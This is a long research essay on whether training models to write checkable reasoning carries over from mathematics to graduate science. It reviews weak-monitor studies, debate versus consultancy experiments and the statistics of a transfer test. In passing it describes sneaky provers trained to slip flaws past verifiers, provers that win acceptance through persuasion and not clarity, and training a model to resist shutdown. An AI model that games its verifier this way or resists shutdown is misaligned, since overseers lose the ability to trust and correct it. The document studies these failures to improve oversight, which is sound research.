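| Llama-3.2-1B | inserted | 40.0% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
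| | natural | 50.1% | 58.0% | 52.0% |

Roytburg and colleagues then asked whether monitors did better on traces from models with high transfer utility. Their clearest results concern precision, the share of rejected traces that are wrong. A monitor with high precision may still have low recall, meaning that it rejects only a small share of the wrong traces. The next table gives the rank correlation between a model's transfer utility and Phi-3-Mini's precision on that model's traces, before and after controlling for trace length.

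| Questions | Errors | Correlation | With length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | inserted | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| | natural | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| LSAT | inserted | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| | natural | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| GPQA | inserted | 0.77 | −0.09 |
| | natural | −0.31 | −0.15 |

Length needs controlling because models that write more also tend to have higher utility. With $T$ for transfer utility, $P$ for precision and $L$ for length, the controlled correlation is

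$$\rho_{TP\cdot L}=\frac{\rho_{TP}-\rho_{TL}\,\rho_{PL}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TL}^2)(1-\rho_{PL}^2)}}.$$

On GPQA, utility and length have a correlation of 0.83. The figures for individual models give a correlation of about 0.9 between length and precision on inserted errors. The product of the two is about 0.75, which accounts for nearly all of the original correlation of 0.77 between utility and precision. On MATH, utility and length are just as closely related, but length predicts precision less well, so most of the correlation between utility and precision remains after accounting for length.

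The GPQA correlation was fragile even before the control. Phi-3-Mini's precision was highest, at 75%, on traces from Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models with the highest utility in this experiment. The published rates are consistent with Phi-3-Mini rejecting just eight traces from each model, six of which were wrong. For both models, it caught only about 14% of the inserted errors.

On mathematics, the correlation for natural errors with length controlled is 0.48, which could easily arise by chance with 11 models. The evidence that transfer utility helps a checker beyond what length explains is strong only for the errors that Gemini inserted. The LSAT result also depends on the monitor. With OLMo-3-7B as the monitor, the correlation for inserted errors was 0.51, but it fell to 0.06 after controlling for length.

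Among GPQA traces with natural errors, Phi-3-Mini caught none of Kimi-K2's and 2.5% of DeepSeek-R1's, but 35% of those from GPT-OSS-20B, which had lower utility. Across the 11 models, recall fell as utility rose (correlation −0.69). Controlling for length weakened the correlation to −0.36, which could be due to chance. Still, a monitor that cannot check the science may accept text that looks thorough. If checkability training on arithmetic made a model's chemistry look more thorough, its mistakes could become harder to catch.

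### Missing facts or weak monitors

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the failure on GPQA to missing knowledge. A reader can check an LSAT deduction against the rules in the puzzle, but graduate science requires outside facts, such as where the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA, and models this small often lack them.

The LSAT results give this explanation some support. Working alone, Phi-3-Mini solved only 20% of the LSAT puzzles and 27% of the GPQA questions, yet it judged natural errors on the LSAT with 83% balanced accuracy. A model can evidently check some answers it could not find, at least when the question contains all the information needed.

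But the 83% may not reflect much logical checking. Phi-3-Mini caught about 95% of Kimi-K2's natural errors on the LSAT but only 7% of those from Gemma-3-12B, whose traces are about an eighth as long. Its detection rate closely tracked trace length. Perhaps it had learned to mark long, laboured attempts as wrong, which doesn't require following the argument.

Inserted errors avoid most of this difficulty. Phi-3-Mini caught between 70% and 88% of them on MATH, depending on which model had written the trace, compared with 14% to 32% on GPQA and 24% to 42% on the LSAT. By this measure, checking logic was closer to checking science than to checking mathematics. Missing facts cannot explain why Phi-3-Mini failed to catch most of the inserted errors on the LSAT, because the puzzles need no outside facts.

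Weak monitors could also explain much of the result. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than guessing on inserted errors in mathematics, and it caught fewer of those errors for models with higher transfer utility (a correlation of −0.75). So even in mathematics, helpful writing can fail to go with good checking if the checker is poor enough. On GPQA, all three monitors were close to guessing. Whatever the reason, their scores for different models would then have been mostly noise, and so could not have correlated reliably with transfer utility or any other measure.

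A third possibility is that the study missed a real link on GPQA because it tested only 11 reasoning models. A rough 95% interval around the controlled correlation of −0.09 runs from −0.7 to 0.6. The corresponding interval for inserted errors on MATH runs from 0.4 to 0.96. The two fields probably differ, but the effect on GPQA could still be moderately useful.

Transfer utility on GPQA may also partly reflect copying, which does not help a reader judge whether an answer is right. The weak model reading a trace has only to pick one of four options, so it can copy an option that the trace names early. When Roytburg and colleagues discarded every partial trace that already stated the answer, Kimi-K2 fell from second to ninth on GPQA, and six of the 12 models moved by at least three places. On the LSAT and MATH, every model except Kimi-K2 moved by no more than two places. The program that detected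 early answers made mistakes, but the difference between fields suggests that copying contributed more to the GPQA scores than to the others.

A stronger monitor would help separate these explanations. Roytburg and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model finish the GPQA traces, and the ranking of the reasoning models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.81, but they report no results for Llama 70B as a monitor. Another good test would be to give a small monitor the relevant facts, such as a table of enzymes and their cutting sites. If missing facts are the obstacle, the monitor should start catching the wrong cutting site but still miss errors of inference. The study also doesn't separate factual errors, such as wrong constants, from faulty deductions, though the instructions to Gemini covered both.

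Lu and colleagues tested larger checkers, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both solver and verifier on the same tasks, which included school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, GPQA and exam questions in the sciences and social sciences. Verification still helped most on mathematics and logic, so the difficulty in other subjects is probably not confined to tiny monitors. But Lu and colleagues did not vary how clearly the solutions were written when they compared subjects. In *Trust but Verify*, chemistry was closer to mathematics than physics was, though on a tiny sample, and this fits poorly with a simple division between facts and calculation.

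Missing knowledge is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the experiment has not isolated it. In a transfer test, a null result with a judge that performs near chance would be weak evidence about the prover, because the test requires a judge that can use good science writing.

### A trait that lasts without helping

Roytburg and colleagues found that models ranked similarly by transfer utility across fields, with correlations of 0.88 between the LSAT and MATH, 0.78 between GPQA and the LSAT, and 0.76 between GPQA and MATH. A model whose mathematics is easy for a weaker model to continue tends to write science that is also easy to continue. Rankings by accuracy were less consistent, with a correlation of only 0.52 between GPQA and MATH.

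Some of this stability comes from how much each model writes. The models that wrote the most in one field usually did so in the others, with an average correlation of 0.86. Once the researchers removed the effect of length, the new GPQA ranking correlated at only 0.44 with the original. The estimates are also imprecise. Resampling the 12 models gives an interval of 0.20 to 0.96 for the correlation between GPQA and MATH.

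Even so, a trait of the writing can persist in a new field after it has stopped helping the checker, so a researcher who tested for transfer by counting steps or grading style could wrongly report success. These models had also trained on many subjects before the study began, so their consistency doesn't show how a model acquires the trait and is no evidence that a trait learned from mathematics alone would carry over to other fields.

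Measures of whether text makes sense have a similar limitation. According to Roytburg and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text. A transfer test could use such a judge to find out why legibility had fallen, but not to measure legibility, since a wrong solution can still make sense.

Ordinary training is unlikely to select for helpful writing by accident. Roytburg and colleagues scored the traces with two general reward models, which developers use to rate text during training, and the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility (correlations between −0.09 and 0.02). A third reward model, built to rate individual steps in mathematics, did no better.

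### Boxed answers outside mathematics

A much simpler experiment tests directly whether a habit learned on mathematics spreads to other subjects. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) taught a small model, Qwen3-4B, to put its final answer in a box. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, in this case worked answers to mathematics questions. They tested the model on requests for things like gift advice, facts and technical instructions.

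After training on the examples alone, the model boxed its answer to 10.3% of the non-mathematical prompts. Adding the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" to every training response raised the figure to 94.5%. The sentence's position, anywhere from first to fifth in the response, made little difference to how well the boxing carried over.

The researchers think the model learns to write the sentence and then acts consistently with it. Inserting the sentence at the start of a response made boxing more likely even without the extra training, which supports this explanation. The boxing rate was 97.4% when the researchers excluded the boxed answer itself from the training signal, so the model didn't need direct practice at producing the box.

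In one control, the researchers replaced the reason with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", a sentence unrelated to boxes, and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. With other filler sentences, the rate was as low as 21.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy say they cannot explain this. The stated reason clearly worked best, but a good part of its effect may have come from adding any fixed sentence to every response.

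Boxing an answer is only formatting, so a model can do it in a new field without knowing anything about that field. The box doesn't help anyone check the answer, so the experiment can't show that checkability transfers. It does give a reason to doubt that even the outward style would transfer without help, since a model given only mathematical examples mostly didn't box its answers in other fields. Checkability training might similarly produce short, explicit steps for word problems but leave the style of immunology answers unchanged. However, Kirchner and colleagues used reinforcement learning with much larger models, so the 10.3% is a poor guide to what would happen in their setting.

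The remedy would be easy to try. Before the game began, an experimenter could train one prover on solutions that include a sentence such as "I show each step so that a reader can check it" and another on solutions with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the first prover's chemistry were easier to judge, the stated policy would explain part of the difference. But the sentence could not supply facts that the prover or the reader lacked.

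De la Fuente and Conmy also found that training on reasoning written by another model lowered accuracy on GPQA, while training on text that the model had rewritten itself preserved more of it. They saw this with two habits other than checkability, concern for animals and resistance to being shut down. An experimenter who trained a prover on solutions from a stronger system might therefore end up with one that made more mistakes in science, and perhaps different kinds of mistakes. Judges' scores could then change even if the prover's writing had become no easier to check.

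### Judges who don't know the subject

Other researchers give the judge more help without changing how the writer is trained. They hide the correct answer from the judge, as a transfer test would, and their results give some idea of how much a reader can gain from text on an unfamiliar subject. In an early example, Bowman and colleagues found that participants working with an unreliable chat model did better on exam questions than either the participants or the model did alone.

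Later experiments mostly compare consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer, with debate, in which two models argue for different answers. In many versions of consultancy, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), both human and model judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the wrong answer was assigned half the time. In the experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

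Someone reading a single solution is much like a judge in a consultancy, who hears only one side of the case. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how judges can go wrong in supervising AI, describes work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. A better writer's solutions are therefore not necessarily easier to check. Checkability training aims to prevent this problem, but its verifier is trained only on mathematics.

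Michael, Khan and their colleagues used questions about stories that the judge could not read. A reader who doesn't know where EcoRI cuts is in a similar position, except that someone in the experiment had the text and could quote from it. The advantage of debate shrank when judges could see the story. Kenton and colleagues used weak models as judges in mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, where there was no hidden text to learn about. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in these tasks and did not consistently beat the judge's own direct answers. Some of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from giving judges missing evidence rather than helping them reason.

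Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps when the judge can see everything. One model proposed a solution and defended it, either alone (consultancy, the baseline) or in a debate with a critic that was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. Because the proposer defended its own solution, it never had to argue for an answer it had judged wrong. This makes the baseline a fairer comparison for a transfer test, where most wrong solutions will be honest mistakes.

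The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. Judges' scores rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that, like balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles by itself, yet the critic raised its score by 14 points. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of these and rejected hardly any more correct ones. A single criticism was as useful as a longer exchange.

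In the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also used only programming problems and visual puzzles, because they found most available question sets too easy for current models or unreliably labelled. In graduate science, a judge may be unable to check the critic's objection for the same reason that it could not check the solution. If a critic objects that EcoRI cuts at a different sequence, a judge that does not know the correct sequence still has to decide whether to trust the critic or the solution.

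In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on less familiar science. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. In five experiments, 507 non-experts chose the claim they believed, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the non-experts to begin with a false general belief about the topic.

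Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single consultant. The rise is statistically significant, and Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs. It is less certain that the debate left people well informed. The debate group's percentages fit a sample of 92, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68% around its final score. That interval includes the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, and the difference between their final scores is too small to rule out chance.

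Debate had mixed effects on model judges. When the judges were not told to adopt a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so their scores are weak evidence about judges who must rely on the text. The human participants had to rely on the text much more.

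Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to another question on the same topic. For example, people might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a benefit that transfers, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the experiment provides no statistical evidence for it. Carry-over is hard to detect with groups of this size, even between two questions about the same aircraft.

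## Designing the transfer test and working out how many questions it needs

A direct test of transfer needs three provers: a starting model and two copies of it trained on mathematics, one for correctness only and the other for checkability. All three would answer the same graduate science questions. For each question, a judge would read one solution without knowing which prover wrote it.

The effect to measure is the difference in balanced accuracy, $B$, between the two trained provers:

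$$\Delta=B_{\text{checkable}}-B_{\text{correctness-only}}.$$

Researchers need to measure $\Delta$ on new mathematics problems as well as on science. If $\Delta$ is close to zero on mathematics, the training failed and researchers can't learn anything about transfer from the science result. If it is 10 points on mathematics and 7 on science, most of the gain carried over.

The test includes the starting model because, on school arithmetic, checkability training mainly prevented damage that correctness-only training would have done. Checkability training can prevent damage in chemistry only if correctness-only training on mathematics harms the chemistry writing. If the two trained provers and the starting model all tie on science, there may have been no damage to prevent. If the two provers tie but the starting model scores higher, the damage spread to science and checkability training didn't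 stop it.

Each judge should see equal numbers of solutions from each prover, half of them correct, in random order. No judge should see two solutions to the same question, because the first would help them assess the second. All judges should get the same information about how often the solutions are right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, asked clinicians to assess a model's answers to 319 medical exam questions. For the last 170, they warned the clinicians that the model got only about 20% of such questions right. The one clinician who assessed the whole set agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it. The agreement rate of the nine others who shared the second assessment hardly changed. A passing remark about one prover's accuracy could therefore shift some judges' verdicts by more than the training does.

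### More persuasive or more legible

A prover can win more acceptances without becoming any easier to check. The rates below are invented to show how this would look.

| Prover | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy if 80% of solutions are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 40% | 65% | 68% |
| More persuasive | 85% | 55% | 65% | 77% |
| More legible | 78% | 34% | 72% | 76% |

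Compared with the baseline, the persuasive prover raises the judge's accuracy by 15 points on correct solutions and lowers it by 15 on wrong ones, so balanced accuracy stays at 65%. An experimenter who counted only accepted correct solutions would prefer it to the legible prover. An experimenter who used plain accuracy on a set where four in five solutions were correct would also prefer it, though narrowly. But if half the solutions are correct, a solution that the judge accepts is right only 61% of the time with the persuasive prover, compared with 64% with the baseline and 70% with the legible prover.

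Balanced accuracy depends on how strict the judge is as well as on how clear the writing is. A judge who accepts nearly everything scores close to 50% however clear the writing. To avoid this problem, the experimenter can ask the judge to give, along with each verdict, a rating from 0 to 100 of their confidence that the solution is correct. The experimenter can then calculate how often a correct solution receives a higher rating than a wrong one, which doesn't depend on how confident the judge must be to accept a solution.

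A fourth prover, trained only to maximise the verifier's score, would help detect persuasion. Kirchner and colleagues used such provers to attack their verifiers, and counted an attack as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. If judges in the science test did as well with the fourth prover's solutions as with the checkability-trained prover's, it would be hard to attribute the gain to the game between helpful and sneaky roles.

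### Length, accuracy and what judges already know

Solution length is the most obvious rival explanation for any difference between the provers, because a judge with a fixed amount of time has less time for each line of a longer solution. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only for correctness wrote longer solutions as training went on, and at 8,000 steps its accuracy fell sharply because its solutions were hitting the length limit. Researchers could adjust for length statistically, as Roytburg and colleagues did.

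Such an adjustment could remove part of the effect being measured, though. If checkability training teaches a prover to put one step on each line, its solutions may get longer for the same reason they become easier to check. A cleaner control would be to ask the starting model for solutions as long as each trained prover's and see whether judges' scores change. Researchers could then report the main difference with and without the adjustment.

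The provers' accuracy determines which questions the wrong solutions come from. A prover that gets 80% of questions right makes its mistakes on the hardest fifth, where judges would struggle no matter who wrote the solution. The test should therefore use a correct and a wrong solution to the same question from each prover, sampling until both appear. For one of their analyses, Kirchner and colleagues drew up to 2,560 solutions per problem to find enough of each. The test must drop questions that a prover always or never gets right. Kirchner and colleagues lost about a third of their problems this way in their human study, and a similar loss would cut the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond to about 132.

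Repeated sampling on multiple-choice questions also collects lucky guesses. Kirchner and colleagues told their contractors to judge the whole solution, but they counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. That did little harm in arithmetic, but in a science test, specialists would ideally check the reasoning of the solutions that end in the right option, or at least of a sample. Even that may be difficult. On a set of programming problems, Recchia and colleagues collected explanations that reached the right verdict about a program by faulty reasoning. Two programmers' descriptions of the flaws in the same explanation matched only 26% of the time, and the best model did no better.

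Judges may also know something about the answer before they read the solution. To measure this, the experimenter can show some of them only the question and the proposed answer, without the reasoning. If these judges score 62% and those who see the full solution score 65%, the reasoning has added only three points. Each prover needs its own control, since one prover's wrong answers may be less plausible than another's, and judges would reject them without reading any reasoning.

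To measure expert performance, researchers should have specialists who haven't seen the answer key judge some of the same solutions. If the specialists score 80% where the bare answer gives 62%, the legible prover in the table has brought outsiders a little over halfway to expert performance. Specialists won't necessarily score near 100%. On the medical questions, a single clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 68%. Those questions were unusually hard, because Recchia and colleagues had picked ones that a version of GPT-4 did badly on. On ordinary programming solutions, one annotator matched the other's verdicts 98% of the time.

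### Natural mistakes and mistakes that specialists wrote

Most of the wrong solutions in the test should be mistakes the provers made while trying to answer correctly, because users will encounter those. But good provers may make too few such mistakes, and these mistakes don't show how judges would handle text meant to mislead them. Researchers can address both problems by adding deliberately wrong solutions.

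Recchia and colleagues built a set of this kind, GPQA Diamond Plus, from 191 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Each question comes with a correct solution in numbered steps and a flawed one that argues for a wrong option. GPT-4 drafted both, and 20 specialists, 17 of them with doctorates in relevant fields, reviewed the drafts. The specialists revised or rewrote 45 of the correct solutions and changed 165 of the 198 flawed ones, usually to make the error harder to see.

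The specialists' instructions required an error subtle enough to fool a reader with little training in the subject, even one with a calculator and time to search the internet. The error also had to have a clear starting point, so that other specialists would agree on the first wrong step. The researchers changed the answer choices for 19 questions, most often because a specialist could not build a decent argument for any of the wrong answers. A prover's honest mistakes include plenty of answers that nobody could defend well, so they are probably easier to catch on average than the specialists' errors. But Recchia and colleagues report no human baseline for catching the flaws in this set, so how often they fool non-specialists is unknown.

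They tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 as judges. The next table compares the results on GPQA Diamond Plus with those on the medical questions, where the wrong answers were mistakes GPT-4 had made.

| Judge | Science, correct accepted | Science, flawed rejected | Medicine, correct accepted | Medicine, wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 68.1% | 100% | 23.8% |
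| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 74.9% | 98.4% | 47.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% | 56.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1% | 92.1% | 95.2% | 78.8% |
| o3-mini | 55.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 78.1% |

The models rejected too many science solutions and accepted too many medical answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected nearly all the flawed science solutions but also most of the correct ones. Llama accepted every correct medical answer but also three-quarters of the wrong ones.

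The two sets also differ in subject, in how the researchers chose the questions and in where the correct solutions came from, so the results don't establish that natural mistakes are harder to spot than written ones. In medicine GPT-4 wrote the correct solutions, while in science they are tidied versions of the question writers' explanations, which may skip steps that a model expects to see. A third set gave results similar to those in science. It has 95 expert solutions to university-level problems, mostly quantitative, into which GPT-4 inserted errors. The models rejected between 82% and 99% of the altered solutions, but accepted only 53% to 77% of the originals. People wrote those originals too, so this set shares the science set's main complication.

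The rest of the collection falls between natural and deliberate errors. For 113 questions on law, surgery and Lojban (an artificial language with a strict grammar), Recchia and colleagues had models argue for each of two opposite answers, and specialists marked the faulty sentences. Llama again tended to accept sentences. On law, it accepted 97% of the sound ones and rejected 45% of the faulty ones. On Lojban, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 60% of the sound sentences and rejected 91% of the faulty ones. So the source of the errors cannot be the whole explanation. To isolate its effect, an experimenter would need natural and deliberate errors on the same questions, in the same style.

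GPQA Diamond Plus can't measure a prover's legibility as it stands, because none of the provers wrote its solutions. One way to fix this is to have each prover rewrite a flawed argument in its own style, keeping the mistake. The set is also useful for choosing a judge. Llama's balanced accuracy on it was 61%, which is above chance and leaves plenty of room for better writing to help. Phi-3-Mini, which scored close to chance on GPQA, would have more room to improve but might not be able to benefit from better writing.

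The specialists recorded the first wrong step in each flawed solution, so Recchia and colleagues could also check whether a judge had rejected a solution for the right reason. GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed science solutions but found the recorded error in only 41%. o3-mini rejected 96% and found the recorded error in 62%. Human judges in a transfer test could mark the first step they think is wrong, which would show whether they had found the mistake or merely disliked the text. Some disagreement about the location is unavoidable, since even a model that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side, with labels, matched the specialists only 74% of the time.

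Deliberate errors may also be confined to one part of a solution. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky prover's solutions. Over the rounds of training, the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low, which suggests that the flaw had shrunk to one spot in an otherwise sound solution. Honest mistakes in chemistry may not be so localized. Recchia and colleagues warn that their artificial errors may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive. The main result should therefore come from natural mistakes, with results on deliberately written ones reported separately as a test of soundness.

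### How many judgements a seven-point gain needs

Suppose the true balanced accuracies are 65% for the correctness-only prover and 72% for the checkability-trained one, as in the invented example. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If every judgement is independent of the others, the number needed for each prover is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.65\times0.35+0.72\times0.28\big]}{0.07^2}\approx 690.$$

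The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The bracket contains the variances of a single verdict for the two provers. Because the denominator is the square of the difference, halving the difference to 3.5 points would roughly quadruple the number of questions needed, to about 2,700.

If one judge reads one solution from each prover to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, the margin of error on the difference between the provers is about 9 points. An experiment of this size would detect a true gain of 7 points only about a third of the time, so failing to detect a gain would be almost no evidence against transfer.

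Persuasion is easier to detect, at least when it is as strong as in the invented example. The experimenter needs about 170 wrong solutions from each prover to detect that judges accept 55% of one prover's wrong solutions and 40% of the other's. A small study might therefore detect that a prover had become more persuasive but miss a real gain in legibility.

### Five judges on one question

The experimenter could ask more judges to read each solution, but their verdicts will not be independent. If a solution names the wrong cutting site for EcoRI, most of the five judges who read it will probably make the same mistake.

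Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect. With $m$ judgements per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between verdicts on the same question, the variance is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times as large as it would be if the judgements were independent. With five judges and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 990 judgements on 198 questions are worth about 450 independent ones. Adding judges raises the total towards a limit of 198/0.3 = 660 and never past it. Even with an unlimited number of judges, GPQA Diamond would fall short of the 690 that the calculation requires.

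| Judges per question | Questions needed | Judgements per prover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 690 |
| 2 | 450 | 890 |
| 5 | 300 | 1,510 |
| 10 | 255 | 2,540 |
| unlimited | 206 | unlimited |

These figures also assume a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much the correlation varies in tests of language models. One test, GSM-Symbolic, generates many variants of a school problem from a single template. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, compared with 9.2 points when each draw had ten variants from each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, while for programming tasks from the same software project it was about 0.04.

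Neither figure describes people's verdicts on chemistry, so the experimenter would need a pilot. In Qiu's tests, pilots of 15 school questions predicted the loss of precision accurately on average, though individual pilots were off by as much as 16%. The pilot must not share questions with the main test. Qiu first split the data by difficulty level, which left most of the pilot's original questions in the other half as easier or harder versions. For a transfer test, the pilot could use the 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set, keeping the better questions for the experiment.

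The sentence-level results of Recchia and colleagues on law show how severe the loss can be. Their 419 sentences came from just ten questions. o3-mini classified 72% of the sentences correctly, and if the sentences had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 4 percentage points. The reported margin, which allows for the grouping of sentences by question, is about 13 points, so the 419 sentences gave only as much information as around 43 independent ones.

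Questions can also be related. If one specialist wrote six questions on the same family of reactions, a judge who misunderstands those reactions may get all six wrong. The analysis should then treat that specialist's questions as a group, which further reduces the effective size of the test.

The limit of 660 depends on what the researchers want to claim. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of unwritten questions. This is the right view for a claim about graduate science. If the researchers cared only about these 198 questions, they could measure the difference as precisely as they liked by using enough judges, but few people would care about the result.

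### The same questions for both provers

The calculation so far has treated the two provers' results as unrelated. But both provers answer the same questions, and a question that is hard to judge will tend to lower both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes part of this shared effect. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions.

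Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation between verdicts on the two provers' solutions to the same question. With $k$ questions and $m$ judges per question for each prover, the variance of the difference is roughly

$$\frac{0.65\times0.35+0.72\times0.28}{k}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}-\rho_c\right].$$

The correlation between provers should be lower than $\rho$, because judges of different provers see the same question but read different text. The next table shows what is achievable with 198 questions and five judges for a few guesses at this correlation, keeping $\rho$ at 0.3.

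| Correlation between provers | Margin of error | Chance of detecting a 7-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 points | 62% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 points | 73% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 points | 87% |

With a correlation of 0.2, pairing makes GPQA Diamond large enough. Pairing helps much less with one judge per question. At the same correlation, it would raise the chance of detecting the gain only from 32% to 39%, because most of the noise then comes from individual verdicts. Using several judges averages out that noise, and pairing removes part of what is left.

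Every prover must supply both a correct and a wrong solution to each question, which will rule out some questions. If only 132 remain, the 87% falls to 71%. Extra judges would help a little, and so would more questions from outside the Diamond set, if their answer keys are as reliable.

The judging is manageable, but good questions are harder to come by. Five judges assessing three provers' solutions to 198 questions would give 2,970 verdicts, compared with the almost 16,000 that Kirchner and colleagues collected. However, a chemistry solution takes much longer than 45 seconds to read.

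Miller reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. In his example, two models each answer 198 questions once, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Sampling ten answers per question reduces this to 7.5. He assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which should halve the variance between questions, but he reduces it by only a third. Correcting this small error gives 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects his advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions. With the correction, his formula gives about 730 questions for detecting a difference of 3 points, instead of 969.

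### Error bars on a small test

Miller computes his error bars from the normal distribution, as is usual. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this makes the bars too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

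The simulated accuracies ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, and the normal approximation is worst near the two ends. Judges who score around 65% or 72% on 198 questions are well away from both, so the warning matters less for the main result. It matters more once researchers divide the results by subject. If judges accept all 20 of the correct biology solutions, for example, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 100%. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating every rate as equally likely, and it gives an interval from 84% to almost 100%.

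The same method extends to balanced accuracy. The experimenter draws many plausible values for the share of correct solutions accepted and for the share of wrong solutions rejected, then averages them in pairs. With several judges per question, the model must also account for the grouping of judgements by question. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every test size. Clustered standard errors, the standard correction, gave inaccurate intervals on small tests. Qiu likewise found that resampling whole groups worked poorly with few groups. With ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. A test with 198 separate questions has enough groups for these simpler methods, but one with ten legal questions has too few.

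The test is least precise when it compares the science gain with the mathematics gain. Mathematics problems are cheap, so the experimenter can measure the gain there almost exactly, say at 10 points. If the science gain is 7 points with a margin of 4.5, the true science gain could be anywhere from a quarter of the mathematics gain to slightly more than the mathematics gain.

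## Recruiting specialists and paying for questions

Each good science question takes hours of specialists' time, so these questions are scarce, and a transfer test therefore measures the gain in science less precisely than the gain in mathematics. The making of GPQA shows how specialists spend those hours.

### How a question reaches GPQA Diamond

A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry writes a four-option question for GPQA. A second specialist in the same field answers it without knowing which option the writer considers correct, then sees the intended answer and comments. The writer revises the question once, and a third specialist attempts the new version. Finally, three people with expertise in other fields try to answer it with web access. They spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. The GPQA team offered them large bonuses for correct answers, so their wrong answers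 probably don't reflect a lack of effort.

Across all the questions the team collected, the specialists chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. When a specialist disagrees with the writer, either the question is faulty or the specialist has made a mistake. The team read all the specialists' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. Up to 26% of the questions may therefore have had something wrong with them. The true share could well be lower, because even specialists in the same subfield know different things, and some will have made mistakes without realising it.

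For example, the first specialist to check a physics question about quantum computing admitted a careless mistake and praised the question. The second pointed out that part of the wording was wrong because it gave a quantum state a property that only quantum channels have. The wording stayed because the team allowed only one round of revision, after the first check.

The outsiders got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which used GPQA Diamond to test methods of spotting a model's false answers. Random guessing would give 25%. If the outsiders either found the answer or guessed at random, they found it about 12% of the time. Such people would suit a transfer test as judges, but they never saw worked solutions, so their score doesn't show how well they would check one.

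Specialists' and outsiders' scores have to be read together. Outsiders would fail a question whose answer key was wrong, so a low score from them is reassuring only if specialists do much better. A high score from specialists could mean that the question is easy for everyone.

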